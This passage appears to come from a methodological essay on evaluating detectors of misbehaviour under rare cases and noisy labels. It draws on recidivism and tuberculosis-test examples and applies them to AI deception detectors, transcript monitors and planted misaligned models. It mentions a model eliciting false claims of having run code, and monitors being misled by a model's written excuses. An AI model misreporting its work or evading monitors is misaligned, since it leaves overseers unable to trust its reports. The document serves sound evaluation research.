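*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) treats transcripts as independent when it calculates sample sizes. It warns that its assumptions may make the intervals too narrow, but also suggests that the intervals could be too wide when the tasks in a benchmark are highly correlated. That suggestion is wrong for anyone who wants to generalise to new tasks, because near-copies of a task add little information, and counting each one in full makes the interval too narrow.

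### False alarms when real cases are rare

A low base rate can make most alarms false even when a detector is accurate. If s is the sensitivity, f the false positive rate and p the base rate, then

share of alarms that are correct = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

Suppose a detector catches 99% of deceptive conversations and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If a developer runs it on a million conversations, of which 100 are deceptive, it catches 99 of them and raises 9,999 false alarms, so about 1% of its alarms are correct.

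For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about one in 10,000. To demonstrate a rate that low under the 3/n rule, a detector would have to be tested on about 30,000 independent honest conversations without raising a false alarm.

Whether this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If a developer has another model review all 10,098 flagged conversations, the flagging has cut the review work by 99% and missed only one deceptive conversation. False alarms matter more to a parole board, because each one may keep somebody in prison.

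Labels are also harder to get right when cases are rare. Suppose that a language model labels the same million conversations, recognises all 100 deceptive ones and mislabels only one honest conversation in a thousand. About 1,000 of its 1,100 positive labels would be false, so a would be 0.91. Tested against these labels, a perfect detector would have an AUC of 0.55. Planted cases have an advantage here that even careful labelling of ordinary traffic cannot easily match.

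Nor can a developer simply count alarms to find out how common deception is. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) gives the necessary correction. If t is the share of cases flagged, the estimated base rate is

p = (t − f) / (s − f)

In the example, this gives the correct answer of one in 10,000. But if the developer believed the false positive rate was 0.9% when it was really 1%, the estimate would be 11 times too high.

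### Several sources of labels

The most direct remedy is to add a second source of labels whose errors have different causes. Suppose that researchers interview everyone in the invented release study, and that half of the reoffenders admit to reoffending, both among those the police caught and among those they missed. If the researchers count a person as a reoffender when either source indicates it, the number of hidden reoffenders falls from 240 to 120, and the AUC of a perfect predictor rises from 0.78 to 0.86. But the interviews don't help if the reoffenders the police missed also don't admit it to the researchers.

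AI researchers can sometimes do this for behaviour that nobody planted. Other researchers had searched for prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, misbehave. They found prompts that made it falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues then trained 5% of the model's adjustable parameters on examples of each behaviour. False claims about code reached 64% of the level produced by unrestricted training, and the other two behaviours reached 0%. The two methods work differently, so their agreement is useful evidence, though it covers only one positive case and two negatives.

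If enough sources label the same cases, researchers can try to estimate all the sources' error rates at once. A latent-class model treats the true state of each case as unknown and infers the error rates from how often the sources agree. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that two tests are enough if researchers apply both to two populations with different base rates. In each population, the cases fall into four groups: positive on both tests, on neither, on only the first, or on only the second. That gives three independent proportions per population, or six in total, which matches the number of unknowns. The unknowns are a false positive rate and a miss rate for each test, and a base rate for each population.

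They applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data from a US school district and a sanatorium. The estimated base rates were 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium, and the estimated miss rates were 3.4% for the standard test and 3.1% for the new one. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by growing the bacteria, the standard test missed 3.0% and the new one missed 3.3%.

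The method also assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations and that the tests make their errors independently given the true state. Hui and Walter thought independence was reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. It is less reasonable in their own example, because both tests could miss a patient whose skin doesn't react.

Both assumptions are doubtful for dangerous behaviour. Researchers could use arrests and interviews as the two tests and two cities, such as Memphis and Nashville, as the populations, but police in those cities make arrests for the same offence at very different rates. For AI, they could apply a probe and a transcript monitor to a group of planted models and a group of ordinary ones. The method would assume that each tool misses natural misalignment at the same rate as planted misalignment, but whether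 it does is what the researchers want to find out.

When two sources miss the same cases, a latent-class model overestimates their accuracy because it treats their agreement as evidence that both are correct. In the extreme case, arrests and interviews identify exactly the same 360 reoffenders, and the model estimates that both sources are perfectly accurate. Two AI monitors built on similar language models could also miss the same cases if the monitored model's written excuses mislead both.

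Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated 504,000 datasets to test how serious it is to wrongly assume that tests err independently. Each dataset had four tests, two of which tended to miss the same ill people. A model that assumed independence typically overestimated the sensitivity of those two by about 9 percentage points, and sometimes by as much as 40. The usual checks identified the correct pair only 10–12% of the time, and wrongly flagged the two unrelated tests in 50–65% of cases.

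Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, conclude that latent-class estimates have no basis when the independence assumption fails, and advise against using the approach in practice. That advice may be too strict where the tests work in unrelated ways. For arrests and AI monitors, though, a latent-class estimate is better treated as one possible answer than as a replacement for the missing ground truth.

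### Reporting a range

Menon and colleagues note that a and b can't in general be worked out from the mislabelled data alone. Researchers can still report how their result would change under different assumptions. Suppose that a study finds a rearrest rate of 38% and an AUC of 0.70, and that nobody was wrongly arrested:

| Share of reoffenders whom the police arrest | b | True AUC |
|---|---|---|
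| 100% | 0 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| 75% | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.61 | above 1 (impossible) |

These corrections all raise the AUC because they assume that the errors are unrelated to the score. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) drops that assumption. It examines COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, which had an AUC of about 0.69 among white defendants. If 5% of these defendants had reoffended without an arrest, the true AUC could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76, and if 12% had, it could be from 0.51 to 0.84.

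The values are lowest if the hidden reoffenders had the lowest scores among those not arrested, and highest if they had the highest. Neither extreme is likely, but arrest records can't rule either out. To narrow the range, researchers need outside evidence about who escapes arrest, such as interviews.

Conclusions about fairness can be even more sensitive to label errors. A risk tool that Fogliato and colleagues built from Pennsylvania sentencing data appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders compared with Black offenders. That difference would no longer be statistically significant if as few as 6.9% of the white reoffenders had escaped arrest, assuming that the records for Black offenders were complete.

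A range of this kind covers errors in the labels but not spectrum bias, because adjusting a and b cannot show how a detector would do on cases the test left out. To address spectrum bias, researchers who use planted models could report results separately for strong and weak versions of each behaviour. If a detector's sensitivity falls steeply as the planted behaviour gets weaker, its average sensitivity over the whole set is a poor guide to how it would do on a natural case.
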